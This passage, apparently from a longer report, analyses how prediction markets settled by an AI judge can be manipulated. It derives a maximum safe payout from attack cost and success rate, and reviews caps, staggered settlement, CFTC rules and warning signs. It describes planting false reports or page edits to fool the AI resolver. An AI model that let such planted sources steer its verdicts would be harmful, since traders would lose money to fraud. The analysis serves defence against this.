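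Long appeals are harder to justify for every market, and people can abuse them. Forcing a vote on Polymarket takes two disputes, which together require $1,500 in bonds. On a market with $10 million locked in it, a five-day delay costs the traders about $13,700. Someone who wanted to cause trouble or delay a rival's winnings could impose a cost about nine times the bonds they lost. A bond that rose with the size of the market would discourage this, but it would also shut out honest people who noticed an error but had little money.

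Some bets are too short for these safeguards. A trader in a five-minute Bitcoin contract won't want to wait six days for the result, so the protection has to come from the price feed, as with the 60-second average.

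## Setting the most money one verdict may carry

Safeguards lower the chance that an attack succeeds but rarely remove it, so a platform also has to decide how much money may depend on one verdict. It can calculate a limit from four estimates:

- W is what the attacker's shares will pay if the false verdict stands.
- q is the average price of those shares per dollar of payout.
- C is the cost of the attack, not counting the shares.
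- p is the chance that the attack succeeds.

The attacker spends qW on shares and C on the attack, and collects W with probability p. The average gain is therefore pW − qW − C, or

W(p − q) − C

The attack loses money on average when W is below C/(p − q), so that is the largest safe payout. If p is no higher than q, the shares make no money on average, so the attack isn't profitable at any size.

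### A bet on a stadium vote

Suppose a market asks whether a town council approved a new stadium. The platform estimates that it would cost $40,000 to get a convincing false report published, and that the report would fool its AI 30% of the time. The losing shares cost an average of 5 cents each. The largest safe payout is $40,000/(0.30 − 0.05) = $160,000.

At $160,000, the attacker pays $8,000 for shares and $40,000 for the report, and collects an average of $48,000, which only breaks even. At $200,000, the average profit is $10,000. If better safeguards cut the chance of success to 10%, the limit rises to $40,000/(0.10 − 0.05) = $800,000.

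| Assumption | Limit if p is 30% | Limit if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | $160,000 | $800,000 |
| The attack really costs $4,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| Side bets at the same price double the prize | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| The attacker also expects an average penalty of $20,000 | $240,000 | $1.2 million |
| The shares cost 1 cent instead of 5 | $138,000 | $444,000 |
| The true chance of success is five points higher | $133,000 | $400,000 |

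A platform that overestimated C tenfold and allowed the full $160,000 would give attackers an average profit of $36,000. The $800,000 limit also depends on the small gap between a 10% chance and a 5-cent price, so an error of a few points in either can cut it in half. Few platforms could estimate p that precisely. A cautious platform would set q to zero, which gives limits of $133,000 and $400,000, and then reduce those to allow for errors in C.

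The platform has to repeat the calculation for every attack it can think of and use the lowest result. A crude $1,000 attack that works 7% of the time gives a limit of $50,000, below the $160,000 for the more convincing false report.

Some attackers also gain without buying shares. If a false report would be worth B to the stadium's builder, the limit falls to (C − pB)/(p − q). With the original estimates, the limit is $40,000 when B is $100,000. Once B passes about $133,000, the attack is profitable without any bet, so no limit on the market can prevent it.

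The rule that Liu and colleagues propose for token votes is a special case. They assume that an attacker with enough votes always wins (p = 1) and ignore the price of the shares (q = 0), so the largest safe payout is C.

### Caps on traders and on markets

A platform can cap the potential payout on each trader's shares. With a cap of $20,000 per account, an attacker needs eight accounts to reach $160,000. Extra accounts are almost free on a platform that identifies traders only by wallet address. If identity checks raised the price of an extra account to $200, eight would add $1,600 to the cost of the attack and raise the safe limit by only $6,400.

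Dai and colleagues suggest capping positions as one remedy for the manipulation of Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, but they did not test such caps. The 821 suspected wallets made about $10,000 each over two months, spread across many contracts, so a cap of a few thousand dollars per contract might not have affected most of the wallets.

Position caps also hurt people who use a market as insurance. A hotel owner who would lose $500,000 if the council rejected the stadium couldn't cover that loss with a $20,000 position. The platform could make exceptions for people with a proven business risk, but some of those people would gain a lot from a false verdict.

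Splitting a position among accounts doesn't get around a cap on the whole market. Once open interest reached $160,000, the platform would stop creating new shares, and newcomers could buy only from existing holders. The cap is stricter than necessary if no attacker could acquire all the losing shares. It also makes the price a worse forecast, because someone with better information may be unable to place a large bet. A trader could also buy enough shares early to reach the cap and keep others out.

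An attacker can get around a cap on one market by betting on a copy of it elsewhere, or on other contracts that use the same source. Ten contracts capped at $160,000 each could together put $1.6 million on one newspaper's report. The cap should therefore apply to the combined total of all contracts that depend on the same source, at least those on the same platform.

A market may already be too large by the time a platform notices. In the system Liu and colleagues propose, a disputed market waits if the voters' deposits are temporarily committed elsewhere. If it needs more than all the deposits combined, a trusted reviewer decides it. A platform with an AI judge could likewise send any market that outgrew its limit to human reviewers. It would have to announce this rule before trading opened, and the reviewers would have to be harder to corrupt than the AI.

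### Changing what a verdict pays

A platform can pay less when somebody disputes the outcome. If winning shares in a disputed stadium market paid 50 cents instead of $1, the limit would become C/(0.5p − q), or $400,000 with the original estimates. That limit holds only if someone disputes every false verdict, so an attacker would look for markets nobody was watching. The lower payout would also hurt honest winners, since a trader who bought at 80 cents and was right would lose 30 cents a share.

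The platform also has to decide who gets the other 50 cents. If it went to the losing side, anyone could buy losing shares for 5 cents, file a dispute and collect 50 cents without corrupting anything. If the platform kept the money, it would profit from disputes. A fund to compensate victims of false verdicts would be a better choice.

Settling over several dates works better against brief interference. Suppose the platform checks the source on five days, and each check decides 20 cents of every $1 share. If corrupting each check costs a separate $40,000, a manipulator must spend $200,000 to collect the full payout, and the limit rises from $160,000 to $800,000. An overnight edit like the one to the map of Myrnohrad would affect only one check. But if one bribe or one planted page corrupts all five, the limit stays at $160,000.

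Honest traders would wait longer for their money, and the method doesn't suit every bet. A festival that wants insurance against rain on Saturday has no use for a contract that also depends on Sunday. For very short bets, averaging has a similar effect. Dai and colleagues note that the hourly event contracts at CME Group, a large futures exchange, settle on an average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. They also suggest closing at a random moment, so a manipulator doesn't know when to push.

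### Refusing a question

Some sources cost so little to corrupt that any safe limit would be too low to be useful. If a $20 edit to a web page fools the AI half the time and shares cost 5 cents per dollar of payout, the largest safe payout is about $44. In such cases, the platform should find a better source or refuse the question.

When a platform refuses a question, honest users lose a forecast and a form of insurance, and they may go to a less careful platform. If a market's creator names several cheap sources instead of one, the platform should check that they are independent before accepting the question.

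### The US manipulation test

US law restricts which contracts an exchange may list, but the restriction doesn't set a dollar limit. Exchanges that offer these bets to the US public must register with the CFTC, and under Core Principle 3 they may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation." According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment published in March, exchanges must also monitor trading to prevent manipulation and disruption of settlement. Where necessary to reduce the threat of manipulation, they must limit speculators' positions or hold large traders accountable for them.

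The exchanges apply the test themselves. They certify that a new contract complies with the law and send the paperwork to the CFTC at least one business day before trading starts. In 2025 they certified about 1,600 event contracts, compared with an average of about five a year from 2006 to 2020. The CFTC's staff probably can't study each contract's settlement source in a day.

Certification also happens before anyone has placed a bet. The stadium contract would be safe with $50,000 at stake and unsafe with $5 million, but the exchange certifies it only once. An exchange could calculate the largest safe payout, include it in the certification and enforce it as a cap.

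In the March notice, the CFTC asked the public how to decide whether an event contract is readily susceptible to manipulation. It also asked how exchanges should add up positions across similar contracts, including those with "the same underlying reference." A rule on adding up positions could limit the total someone could win by manipulating one source, but it wouldn't apply to offshore platforms.

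The CFTC also asked whether exchanges should be allowed to lend traders part of the price of their shares, which traders currently have to put up in full. This could make attacks cheaper. If an attacker could buy a 5-cent share with 1 cent of their own money and disappear after losing, q would in effect fall to 1%, and the $800,000 limit would drop to about $444,000.

### Federal guidance on sources

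The CFTC's staff advisory *Certain Contract Markets* (September 2025) was mostly about disruption. According to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory On Certain Contract Markets* (2025), staff reminded exchanges and brokers to prepare for a lapse in government funding. A shutdown can affect verdicts too, because it may delay the official figures on which contracts settle.

A staff advisory from March 2026 dealt with sources. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) lists three steps for sports contracts: use official league data to settle the contract, share information with the organizations that monitor the sport's integrity, and explain whether the contract fits the league's standards. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* says the advisory's principles also apply outside sports.

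A league's official data is probably much harder to falsify than a web page, and the league has a reputation to lose. But if every exchange settles bets using the same data feed, one false entry could decide all of them.

In June, the CFTC proposed rules, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), for contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity. The regulator would consider the risk of manipulation and any "settlement integrity deficits" when deciding whether to ban such a contract. No single factor would be decisive, and the likelihood of pushing traders to less regulated foreign markets would count against a ban.

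This extra review would presumably cover a bet on the capture of a Ukrainian town but not one on the temperature in Paris. The CFTC emphasizes that contracts outside the extra review still have to pass the ordinary manipulation test.

In September, CFTC staff took a firmer position on "mention markets," which are bets on whether someone will say a certain word or attend an event. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*, reported that exchanges now have to make a stronger case before listing them. In these markets, the speaker can decide the outcome with almost no effort. A perfect AI judge wouldn't prevent this, because it would correctly report that the speaker had said the word.

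### What exchanges have done

Some exchanges have chosen sources that fit this guidance. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) describes a partnership between Major League Baseball and Polymarket, announced in March along with an integrity agreement between the league and the CFTC. Nasdaq's new fixed-payout options settle on the exchange's closing auction, according to Dai and colleagues. Manipulating that auction should be expensive, because it sets the day's final price for many heavily traded stocks. Kalshi now has a weather company check temperature readings against nearby stations.

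Exchanges also watch who is betting. In May 2025, videos on social media appeared to show a political candidate trading on his own candidacy on Kalshi. The exchange contacted him the same day, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets* reports that Kalshi has since required traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work. This check could help Kalshi spot a mapmaker's employee betting on the map, but it would not identify a friend of the employee who placed the same bet.

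### Warning signs before payment

Even with a well-chosen limit, a platform should look for signs of manipulation before it pays, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Large late bets on an unlikely outcome | A trader has seen real news first | Look for the news, and for new accounts or unusually large stakes |
| The only pages on an obscure question are new | Honest reports of a recent event are also new | Check each site's history and who runs it |
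| One source disagrees with its peers | A local storm, or the first outlet to report a change | Ask the source, or wait for its next update |
| A source changes just before the deadline | A routine correction | Check whether the change lasts |
| The AI's answer changes if one page is removed | That page is the only official record | Confirm the record with the office that published it |
| Open interest suddenly passes the limit | A popular event is about to start | See who would collect the most from an upset |

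The Bitcoin contracts show how often an alarm can be false. Dai and colleagues used the same threshold for unusual late trading before and after Polymarket began settling on an average price. It flagged 10.3% of contracts before the change and 6.2% afterwards, even though the late orders no longer helped unlikely outcomes win. With 288 five-minute contracts a day, the later rate would produce about 18 alarms a day, few of which would indicate a corrupted result.

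A combination of signs works better. In the 79 days before the change, a side priced at 90 cents or more lost 27% of the time when a flagged burst of orders went against it, compared with 0.7% in normal contracts. After the change, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%.

The researchers also considered whether the late orders were hedges, trades that a market maker places to offset the risk of shares it has sold. They rejected this because the value of a nearly decided contract barely responds to the price of Bitcoin, so there is little risk to offset. A hedger would also buy gradually as the risk built up, but net Bitcoin buying was still about zero 215 seconds into the five minutes and surged only at the very end.

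Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target 10 of 10,000 markets, and a detector flags nine of them but also flags 5% of honest markets. It will raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all alarms will be real.

The response to an alarm should therefore be mild, such as a day's delay and a human check. Canceling the bet and refunding everyone would hurt honest winners far more, and would reward losing traders for setting off the alarm.
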